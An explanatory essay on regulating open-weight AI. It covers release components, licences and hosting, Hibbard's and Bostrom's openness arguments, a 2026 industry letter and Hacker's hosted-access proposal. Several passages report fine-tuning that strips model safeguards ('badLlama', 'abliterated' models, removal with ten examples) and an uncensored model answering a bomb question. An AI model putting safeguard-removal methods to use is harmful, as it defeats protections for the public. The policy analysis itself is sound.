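# Regulated access to open-source AI, and whether a partially open model is still open source

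## What an AI release consists of and the ways to limit it

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, a long computation that adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting its training data. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so the developer has to decide who gets them, on what terms, and what else to release with them.

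Meta first released Muse Spark as a closed model and later released a version with open weights. At its launch in April 2026, the public could use the model only on Meta's website and in its app, and a few selected customers could reach it through an API (an interface that lets their programs send it requests). The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the first Meta model without open weights. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a version whose weights, 816 billion numbers in all, anyone can download. Three days earlier, Meta had unveiled a newer model, Wonder, which it keeps closed, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

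People who used Muse Spark in April sent every question to Meta's computers and got whatever version Meta was running that day, whereas anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open has a copy that Meta cannot change, monitor or take back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control how you deal with it.

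Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data may be secret and its licence may forbid many uses. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers and users get only its answers.

### What each part of a model is good for

Weights are one of six things a developer can publish or hold back.

| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
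| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Run the model, given the code and the hardware; train it further |
| Architecture | The plan by which the numbers combine to turn an input into an output | Write a program that runs the weights; train a new model on the same plan |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and computes answers | Run the model without writing that program |
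| Training code | The program and settings that produced the weights | See how the developer trained the model; repeat the procedure |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learned from | Look for the origin of an error; together with the training code, rebuild the model |
| Documentation | The developer's account of the data, the tests and the known limits | Judge whether the model suits a purpose; plan research on it |

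The obstacle to running a model is usually hardware, not code. Free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp already run Muse Spark Open, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). These programs have the model's architecture written into them, so a developer that wants strangers to run its weights can hardly keep the architecture secret. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware cost of running Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each. At the original two bytes per weight, it fills 810 gigabytes and needs eleven chips, or twelve if the user wants to feed in texts of the maximum length. The chips therefore cost between $200,000 and $300,000, before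 servers and electricity.

Solaiman and colleagues draw from this a distinction between release and access. A model can be fully released and still be inaccessible to most people who would like to use it, while a closed model with a good chat window reaches millions. Hardware has become less of a barrier since they wrote. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, which has twice as many weights as the old Llama, can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, though these are still expensive.

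A recipient who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. This costs a small fraction of the original training. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Open-Access AI* (2024) gives the example of a general language model that engineers train on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes like him. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced code for fine-tuning on the day the weights came out. Fine-tuning works as well for removing behaviour as for adding it. People fine-tuned a Llama model into "badLlama", which had lost its safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries when it searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for "abliterated", a slang word for models with the refusals cut out.

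Inspection is harder, because anyone can open the file of weights but nobody can read it the way a programmer reads a program. In Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, Heather Meeker, an open source licensing lawyer, doubts that seeing the weights means much, since you can't work out what the model does by looking at them. That is a little too bleak, because a researcher who has the weights can record and alter what happens inside the model while it runs, which is impossible through a chat window. But some questions can't be answered without the training data. Nobel and colleagues mention the word "delve", which chatbots overuse, perhaps because the training data included formal Nigerian English. Someone with only the weights could guess at that cause but couldn't check it.

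Rebuilding a model, or training a different one in its place, takes the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Nobel and colleagues compare training to baking, because you can't recover a recipe by taking the cake apart. Their example is Llama 3, a large improvement on Llama 2. No outside engineer, however good, could have built it from Llama 2's published weights, because Meta had not released the training data.

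Developers hardly ever publish this last part. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source, asks for. Meeker thinks that releasing all the data is probably impossible in practice for most models that people care about, and that rebuilding a model would be extremely difficult even with everything available. One exception is a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the model's weights, data and training code.

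### Why software has one source and a model has several

"Open source" comes from software, where it stands for four freedoms: anyone may use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it, changed or unchanged. In 1998 the Open Source Initiative turned these into ten criteria for licences, the Open Source Definition. A licence here is written permission from the copyright holder, and an open source licence gives that permission to everybody in advance, as Robertson (2026) explains in *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* Her example is a website plugin whose maker has stopped updating it. A user who needs a repair can copy the code, fix it and publish the fixed version without asking anyone.

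This works because software comes in two forms. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which computers run and people can barely read. If you have the source, you can study it, edit it, and make a new binary at almost no cost. If you have only the binary, you can do little more than use the program and pass it on. The freedoms to study and to modify therefore both depend on one object, the source code, and a licence that guarantees access to it guarantees both. Apple could build Darwin, the system underneath macOS, out of older open projects because it had their source code.

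Which part of a trained model counts as its source code depends on the kind of change one wants to make. The weights resemble a binary in that a machine produced them, they run, and nobody can read them. But they also resemble source code, the form in which one makes changes, because a developer that wants to adjust its own finished model usually starts from them. For a deeper change, such as using a different architecture or removing a bias the model picked up from its data, the developer goes back to the training code and the data, which then look more like the source.

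Lawyers disagree about whether a machine learning model has a source. Meeker says it does not, and that calling a model open source stretches a software idea to cover something else. Nobel and colleagues treat the data and training code as the source, and they call models like Llama "open-access" because these parts are missing. Neither answer follows from the software definition of open source alone, which was not written with trained models in mind.

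When a developer publishes weights and little else, people can still use and share the model fully, if the licence permits, and can modify it by fine-tuning. Of the four freedoms, the freedom to study the model is reduced the most, for the reasons given above.

### Licence, gate and hosting

The limits described so far come from withholding parts of a release. A developer can also limit how others use the parts it releases, with three tools that people tend to confuse with one another in public debate.

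A licence restricts what recipients may legally do with a model's files, though they remain technically able to do anything with them. Muse Spark Open's licence requires a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model as an online service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models under permissive terms such as the MIT licence, which requires little more than credit. Llama 3.2's licence forbade a list of uses and barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta licensed them separately. Such terms constrain firms that have lawyers and something to lose, but they did not prevent badLlama, which Nobel and colleagues think plausibly broke Meta's licence.

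A gate limits who receives the files. Before the download, someone checks the applicant or requires them to accept set terms. Meta gated its first Llama weights in 2023, sending them to researchers whose requests it had approved. After the download, the developer has no more technical control over the files than if it had posted them on a public page.

When a provider hosts a model, the files stay on servers it controls. The provider sees the requests and can refuse some of them, close an account, or quickly change the model. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, it banned the accounts and reported them, which it could do because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. A provider can also let customers modify a hosted model. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models through an API, on OpenAI's servers and with limits on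 the data they may use, so customers get a modified model without receiving its files.

Developers can combine these limits. Anthropic hosts its Mythos Preview model and also restricts who can use it. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that only selected organisations have access, for defensive security work. Muse Spark Open has a restrictive licence but little or no restriction on who can access it. Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model, has neither restriction, since Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence.

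A gated download limits who can get a model today, but whether access stays limited depends largely on the licence. Suppose a university gives the weights of a medical model only to accredited hospitals. Under a free licence, the first hospital to receive the weights may lawfully post them online for anyone to download. If the licence forbids redistribution, a hospital that posted them would breach its terms.

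Hosting a model limits its release only while the provider alone holds the weights. Groq, Together AI and several other companies offer Muse Spark Open through their own APIs, and their customers use it much as they would use Claude. But a customer who dislikes Groq's rules can use the same model through another host or run it themselves.

### Why it matters now, and the two questions

Governments and companies are still making these choices, and some are changing their minds. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families, announced its latest flagship model without releasing the weights. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced plans to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, with possible limits on overseas use of "world-leading" language models. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated a ban on open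 weights over the summer and decided against it.

Most options between a full ban and full publication are some kind of partially open model, where the developer publishes some parts or grants some freedoms and withholds others. One question is whether such a model is still open source. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) finds no single accepted definition of "open" for AI, and companies, regulators and the Open Source Initiative all have reasons to want their own. Even if they agreed on a definition, there would still be the practical question of whether partial openness keeps the benefits of both open and closed release or gives up too much of both. Open release lets people run, check and adapt a model themselves, while closed release lets the developer refuse requests and withdraw access.

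## The case for open source AI, from Hibbard to the 2026 industry letter

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early case for full openness in *Open Source AI*, a short paper for a workshop in March 2008. He was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, which he expected to arrive this century. He used "open source" to mean that whoever builds such a machine should publish its design.

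Hibbard thought that under existing laws, intelligent machines would cause chaos. They would do every job more efficiently than people, so everyone would lose their work while the machines' owners grew rich. People with money would also buy artificial extensions to their own brains, and everyone else would no longer understand the language the cleverest people and machines used to discuss politics. Hibbard wanted people to worry about a small group using AI to rule the rest, as well as about machines turning on humanity, which was the subject of most warnings about AI.

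### Corruption, errors and politics

Hibbard's main argument is about agents, meaning people who make decisions on behalf of others, as legislators do for voters and executives for shareholders. Agents can serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they do. Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI, and the officials and executives who control its funding, are agents for all of humanity because their decisions will affect everyone. The law doesn't treat them as agents, so they may feel no duty to humanity. Even those who accept the duty will face intense temptation to serve themselves because the stakes are so high. He therefore wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as agents and demand transparency from them, including an open source design.

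The last step of Hibbard's argument needs more support. Shareholders watch a company's managers through accounts and votes, without seeing its engineering drawings. To watch AI developers, the public would mainly need to know what the developers plan and what their systems do. Publishing the design helps if the developers might lie about those things, an argument Hibbard added in 2016.

Hibbard also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had proposed designing an AI along with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans however it evolved. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove something about the AI's intentions. Hibbard thought this didn't avoid the problem,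 because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof about them also requires a proof about what it can achieve there.

That is doubtful, since a system can keep its aims and still fail to achieve them, but Hibbard's conclusion does not depend on it. If there is no guarantee, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws, and a published design lets anyone look. If there is a proof, publication still helps, because other mathematicians often find errors in proofs and outsiders can check that the design meets the proof's conditions. The argument is weaker for today's models than for the programs Hibbard had in mind, because nobody can read a file of weights as programmers read source code.

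Hibbard's last argument is political. He expected a strenuous public fight over AI and thought open designs would set a cooperative tone by reassuring people that they and experts they trusted had a part in the decisions. He found the Singularity Institute's position puzzling because its leader insisted that AI must obey strict constraints but had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard asked who would enforce the constraints if governments didn't.

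Hibbard cited his own software as evidence. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, a system for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source. None of his fears about doing so came true, and its users were generous and helpful, while the users of a proprietary system in his department had technical problems and mistrusted each other. Hibbard calls this evidence anecdotal. It is also weak evidence about AI, because hardly anyone has a reason to misuse a program for drawing weather maps.

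### Hibbard's answer to misuse

Hibbard admits that open source AI may help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He argues that benign and competent people should build better ones, and that these "good guy" AIs should then restrain the "bad guy" AIs. He expects the good side to win because liberal democracies lead in science and their governments control more technological resources than any other institution.

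This needs time, and Hibbard thought there would be plenty. He expected progress to be gradual up to human level, with the public getting used to talking computers and household robots along the way. Even after the first human-level AI, he thought years or decades might pass before an explosive rise in intelligence, because a brain has to learn by interacting with the world and can't speed that up.

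He grants that secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons has arguably been good for humanity. These weapons are useful only for killing, and the elites who hold the secrets have reasons not to use them, since doing so would destroy productive capacity and the elites' own legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would suffer neither loss and would gain power. AI can also help its owner prevent others from developing the same technology, much more than a bomb can.

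These are good reasons to think secrecy is more dangerous with AI than with weapons, but they don't show that publication is safe. That depends on whether the good side stays ahead.

### The 2016 reply and the Volkswagen example

Hibbard returned to the subject in March 2016, when he, Goertzel and colleagues launched a petition for open AI development in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for transparency about what AI is used for as well as how it works. They expected AI to hide advertising and political persuasion in ordinary conversation, and thought people could resist this only if they knew about it. They also pointed to the way Linux programmers find and repair weaknesses in a shared operating system.

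Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hibbard's post *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016) that she supported his demand for transparency about AI's uses and workings. But she thought that open-sourcing advanced AI, his other demand, would be dangerous, because lay people might run buggy code and bad actors could take code that had no safeguards. Other critics cited the essay "Should AI Be Open?", about what happens when a published AI reaches "Dr. Evil" and "Dr. Amoral" as well as "Dr. Good".

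Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that open source might help people with bad intentions. But he expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. He argued that a project of that size would be hard to keep secret, because it would use enormous resources and would have to interact with the world to gain knowledge. He thought governments, helped by AI, could detect and stop such a project, provided that overwhelming public opinion against secret AI pushed them to act.

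He gave further reasons to doubt a sudden takeoff. The winner of the race would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so it could gain little by using them better. Mammal brains also differ ten-thousandfold in volume, but the number of steps separating their neurons stays at about 2.6 because larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI works like a brain, each addition gets harder as the system grows.

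Hibbard expected a few large AIs to dominate even if AI were developed openly, because an early system would earn money that could buy it more intelligence. He thought this made public oversight of them more urgent. He most feared social manipulation, which he saw as a natural extension of what internet companies already do. He thought ordinary regulation wouldn't prevent it, because AI's complexity makes it ideal for regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

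Hibbard used the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of what secrecy allows. Trade secret protection let the company claim that its cars' software did one thing when it did another. He wanted the public to be as outraged by large secret AI projects as Volkswagen owners were by the scandal, so that the best developers would refuse to work on such projects. He was encouraged that Google DeepMind was publishing its work at the time.

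The example fits conventional software better than trained models. An engineer who had Volkswagen's source code could look for the instructions for cheating, but a model trained to steer its users towards a product may contain no such instructions. The evidence would be in the training data or in the developer's contracts with advertisers, and the developer can publish the model's weights without revealing either.

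### Did Hibbard propose gated release?

Hibbard's 2008 paper and his 2016 reply do not propose gated release for powerful models, whether through approved users, tiers or stages, and neither do the 2016 article and petition. Some accounts of this debate nevertheless name him as a proposer of gated release, together with the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who did argue for regulated access.

Hibbard lists his writings up to 2025 on a web page called *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. Transparency and regulation recur throughout, but he describes no entry as a plan for limiting who may have a model. The closest is a 2020 proposal for policies on how people use information processing equipment, meant to preserve human freedom as the equipment becomes more intelligent. In *We Need AI Transparency* (2019), he warned that whoever controls the servers behind billions of connected cameras and microphones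 will gain absolute power.

Hibbard wanted AI to be regulated. On the same page he wrote that the public should exercise "collective, democratic control" over AI, and in 2006 he suggested that a conference on the singularity invite someone who favoured regulating AI without banning it. He wanted the public both to control AI and to see its design, though readers may have taken his support for regulation as a proposal to restrict access.

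### How his premises look in 2026

Hibbard was right that people would meet weaker AI first, largely through conversation, and that politicians would then argue about it. But his answer to misuse also requires AI to progress slowly compared with politics, and progress can be too fast for legislatures even without a sudden jump. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), more capable models come out seemingly every other week, while governance lags, particularly on how and when to release powerful ones.

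He was also right that few could afford to train a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that run AI, and China has about 15 per cent. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs.

However, Hibbard assumed that someone who copied a published design would still need a giant computer to make it work. Open weights have already been trained on such a computer, so anyone who downloads them skips the most expensive step. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer machines. The price of getting answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A great many people can therefore use and alter leading models that only a few could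 train.

This also weakens his claim about detection. A government might notice a secret training run, which takes a data centre and a lot of electricity, but it has little chance of noticing a downloaded model on somebody's own computer. Even hardware can escape notice for a while. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips from October 2024 to May 2025, and the US Department of Justice had broken it up by December 2025.

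When everybody downloads the same model, Dr. Good also loses any advantage over Dr. Evil in model quality. To win, Dr. Good then needs more hardware, more colleagues, or a stronger model that somebody has kept closed.

### Bostrom on openness and the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the same question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the same year as Hibbard's petition. By openness he mostly meant publishing source code and research promptly. He thought this was probably good in the near term, because it spreads useful technology at little cost. He was concerned about two problems in the last stretch before superintelligent AI: making the AI do what its designers intend, and making sure the people who control it use it for the common good.

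Openness makes the race closer, since developers who share algorithms and code differ mainly in their computing power and data. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can add it and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a month behind can't. If enough teams are competing, at least one will probably go ahead without it. A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable.

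This is the strongest point against Hibbard, who wanted publicity to expose developers who cut corners so that the public could stop them. That might work in one country, but it would have to work wherever a capable team exists, and openness creates more of them. Bostrom's six months was only an illustration, but if open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary*, the leading closed developers could hardly pause for six months and keep their lead.

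Bostrom also doubts that good AIs would hold bad ones in check. If many developers build on the same published code, their systems may all have the same flaw. Even a varied group of AIs might not protect humans. He notes that having many modern humans competing with one another did little to protect other hominid species.

Bostrom gives a mixed answer on whether openness prevents a small group from taking over. Openness makes the race closer, so one developer is less likely to get far enough ahead to keep all the benefits. But it also helps small teams, and he explains why with a simple model. In the model, each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate of *r* per year, and the AI requires *k* such ideas. A person working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* people who pool their work,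 the probability for each idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the person working alone.

With *ry* = 0.1 and a group of ten, for example, *q*/*p* is about 6.6. The group is then about 13,000 times as likely to succeed if five ideas are missing, but only 6.6 times as likely if one is missing. Openness shares most of the ideas and leaves each team few to find, so a handful of people who happen on the last one could win. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. The model applies where ideas are scarce and hardware is plentiful. Where hardware is scarce, openness favours whoever already has money and computing power, and today's concentration of chips looks more like the second case.

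Some of Bostrom's analysis supports Hibbard. Developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because its abilities are tested all the time, so outside scrutiny may improve safety work more than it speeds up everything else. Bostrom finds openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. Much of the openness that Hibbard's argument about agents requires is of these kinds, and a developer can provide it without publishing the model.

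Bostrom also considers starting open and closing later, when the danger is greater. That might capture the early benefits, but a developer that is free to close can't credibly promise to share advanced AI with everyone, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness. He analyzes incentives without data and calls his conclusions tentative. But his argument about the race doesn't depend much on data, because it holds wherever safety work takes time and a competitor is close behind.

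### The industry letter of July 2026

Ten years later, companies were making the case for openness. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) dates from 24 July, in the summer when Washington was debating a ban on open weights. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, and Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies behind it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the number at 235 by 2 August, and reports that Microsoft led the effort and that OpenAI signed late. The longer list includes Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

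The signatories compare the choice facing the United States with the rise of open source software in the 1980s, when its pioneers rejected the belief that software advances only under tight company control. Much of their case is economic. With open weights, a hospital or a small firm can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading model only when it needs one. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. More companies can compete in models, chips, cloud services and applications.

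They also argue that openness makes AI safer. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Someone can break into a closed model, or it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a problem in one can affect many people. When a model is open, many researchers can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. This extends Hibbard's argument about many minds from an AI's design to its weights.

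The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". After release, the developer no longer controls the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can recall a model, a rule that waits for demonstrated harm can apply only to later models, not to the one that caused the harm.

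The argument about defenders gives a good reason to provide capable models to the people who protect hospitals and power grids, but Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview does that without giving the model to everybody. The letter contains no data for its economic or safety claims, and many of its signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, and Baseten, Groq and Together AI charge customers for running them.

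The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers better access to computing power, to support shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want to protect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and to leave unlawful copying of closed models to targeted laws. No signatory promises to release anything. They do not ask for training data to be published, or for the transparency Hibbard wanted about what companies use AI for. They write of American leadership, whereas Hibbard hoped for cooperation.

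*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues more fully for waiting on evidence. It concedes that a developer may find a dangerous ability only after release, when the model can no longer be withdrawn, and that only a few firms may be able to pay for training at the frontier. It would still permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. If necessary, developers would have to obtain an outside evaluation before release and share the results with a government institute.

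This partly addresses the problem of irreversible release, because testing comes first. But the commentary relies on the judgement that even the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Since then, Anthropic has restricted Mythos Preview and China has planned its export ban, so both have concluded that the advantage is no longer negligible, at least for cyber attacks.

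### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open weights are one of the few ways for countries that can't train leading models to have an AI they control, since the alternative is to send their data to a foreign company's servers. If rich countries restrict open weights and offer nothing in their place, he expects the risk to move to places where fewer people can see it, as people turn to unofficial tools, depend more on foreign clouds, or switch to suppliers outside Western rules.

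His evidence for this displacement is indirect. He cites the chip smuggling, which was a response to controls on hardware, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows how readily people evade a ban at work, but most such tools are hosted services, and it didn't cover what people do when they can't download weights. His claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

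He makes a stronger point about fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2024) removed the safeguards from the open Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's API, from the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed as few as ten adversarial training examples and less than $0.20. Restricting downloads therefore doesn't by itself stop people from removing safeguards. Hosting still helps, because OpenAI can screen the training examples or withdraw the service.

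Gomes wants to build the controls into the chips. One proposal, FlexHEG, would add a tamper-proof processor to AI chips to check how their owners use them. It could confirm, for instance, that a training run stayed below a computing limit without revealing anything else about the model. He suggests three starting rules: large training runs leave a signed record, chips regularly report that they comply, and the most capable models run only as registered copies on approved hardware. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This doesn't conflict with Hibbard's rejection of nuclear weapons as an argument for secrecy, because Gomes uses nuclear controls as a model for inspections.

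Most of this doesn't exist yet. Existing chips would stay in use for years, and the scheme needs the cooperation of Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Protected computing mostly runs on ordinary processors, and GPUs were on average twelve times as fast in the tests Gomes cites. Gomes accepts that governments could use such controls to shut down research or businesses they dislike, and he wants several parties to approve any intervention.

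Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. His own rule for the most capable models limits access. If a model can run only as registered copies on approved hardware, people may still be able to download its weights, but they can't freely copy and run them.

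## Hacker's case for regulated access to powerful open models

Gomes would use the chips to limit copying. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), had proposed a limit in 2023 that needs no new hardware. The public would use powerful models on the developer's servers, and the developer would not give anyone the weights.

Hacker (2023) wrote *AI Regulation in Europe*, a book chapter from October, while the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was still under negotiation. He called the Act a step in the right direction with real shortcomings, and wanted immediate action on protocols for "regulated access to high-performance, potentially open-source AI systems".

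### From a ban at 10^23 to a suggestion at 10^24

On 8 December 2023 the EU's negotiators agreed on the Act. They put extra safety duties, such as adversarial testing, on general-purpose models (which can do many different tasks) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Lawmakers use this number as a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. As Hacker read the deal, developers of open source models below that threshold were exempt from even the minimum duties that applied to other developers.

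Two days later, Hacker (2023) responded in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. He called the exemption for powerful open models "questionable" and the training-compute threshold too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 FLOPs, which would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard.

For open models he went further and recommended prohibiting open release from as little as 10^23 FLOP, allowing only hosted access. This seems inconsistent with his request for minimum standards for open source models at 10^24, because the prohibition would leave no published models at that level for the standards to cover.

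In comments on the near-final text in January 2024, Hacker suggested that developers offer models trained with about 10^24 FLOP only through an API or another form of hosted access. This threshold was ten times the one he had proposed six weeks earlier. He also added a caveat, missing in December, that there was little evidence that open release adds much risk.

Two days after those comments, he joined a press briefing, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). Asked what mattered most, he said lawmakers should concentrate on the few areas where AI can do serious damage to society, naming biological terrorism, chemical terrorism and cybersecurity. For most other harms, he preferred relying on existing laws that punish bad results, such as those on discrimination and liability, to dictating each step to developers. So by January he saw the limit on powerful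 open models as an exception to a fairly light approach to regulation.

### Why he would keep the weights on a server

Hacker's first reason is that people can easily remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded the full model. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, reports in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023) that one of his students installed "Llama 2 Uncensored" on a laptop in 15 minutes. It gave the student compelling, if not fully coherent, answers to a question about building a bomb from household materials. Meta had released the original Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use.

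His second reason is that such models are essentially dual-use goods, products with both civilian and military uses that governments commonly let companies sell only under conditions. Hacker concluded that nobody should make them freely available to the general public for any use and any modification, because the results could include malware and biological or chemical terrorism. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist at LMU Munich who helped invent the image generator Stable Diffusion, doubted on the same panel in January that comparisons with weapons help. He said an atomic bomb has one purpose, whereas generative AI has millions of possible uses. This is a stronger argument against banning the technology than against offering it only through hosted access, since a provider can serve nearly all of those uses from its own servers.

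Hacker also relies on the law and economics principle that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. He thinks that with AI this is usually the developer of the underlying model, because fixing a fault there once is better than fixing it a thousand times in the products built on top. This argument favors hosting a model over releasing it for download. A provider can repair a hosted model for everyone at once, but users who have downloaded a model must each install the repair, and those who want the fault will leave it in.

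To show that regulation is affordable, Hacker cites a study by The Future Society, which estimated compliance costs for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at roughly 1 per cent of development costs. That figure is weak evidence that his own proposal for open models is affordable, because a company like the French developer Mistral, which publishes weights, would have to pay for testing and would also lose the users and reputation that open release brings.

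### The evidence he found thin

Hacker's argument holds only if people can strip out a model's safeguards and the stripped model then helps them do damage they couldn't have done otherwise. There is plenty of evidence for the first condition. His caveat concerns the second, which researchers call marginal risk. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, marginal risk was central to a December 2023 policy brief by Stanford and Princeton researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, which asked policymakers to consider what danger an open release adds compared with closed models. The uncensored model answered the question about the bomb for Harris's student, but it added no danger if a library book answers that question better.

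Hacker can still defend his proposal without strong evidence, because a developer that keeps a harmless model on its servers can publish it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. *Beyond the Binary* makes the same point about containment and recommends tiered release, where different people get different levels of access. But a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company can't use a hosted model while it waits, and the wait may never end if nobody defines what evidence would end it.

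Opponents put the burden of proof on those who want limits. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the US government that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. The commentary in AI Frontiers argued similarly. These objections are stronger against a rule for all open models than against one for only the most capable few, so how well they apply to Hacker's proposal depends largely on which models the threshold would cover.

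### What 10^24 FLOP would catch

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how to change each weight, which takes about four more operations per weight.

Take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its training needs 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just below Hacker's January line. With 70 billion weights the result is 6.3 × 10^24, more than six times the line. For the same amount of text, four sizes of model compare like this:

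| Weights used for each token | Training compute | Lines the model crosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | None |
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Hacker's December line (10^23) |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Both of Hacker's lines |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Both of Hacker's lines and the Act's (10^25) |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the January threshold at about 11 billion weights. The 8-billion-weight model would also cross it if the developer trained it on 21 trillion tokens, although its size and the computer needed to run it would stay the same.

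Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only those. This makes little difference for the biggest models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. If Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, it would have to use fewer than 11 billion of its weights, or 1.4 per cent, for each token to stay below the line, so it would almost certainly be above it. So, probably, would the flagship models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which dominate the open-weight field according to CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. The models left for free download would be roughly those that run on a good laptop.

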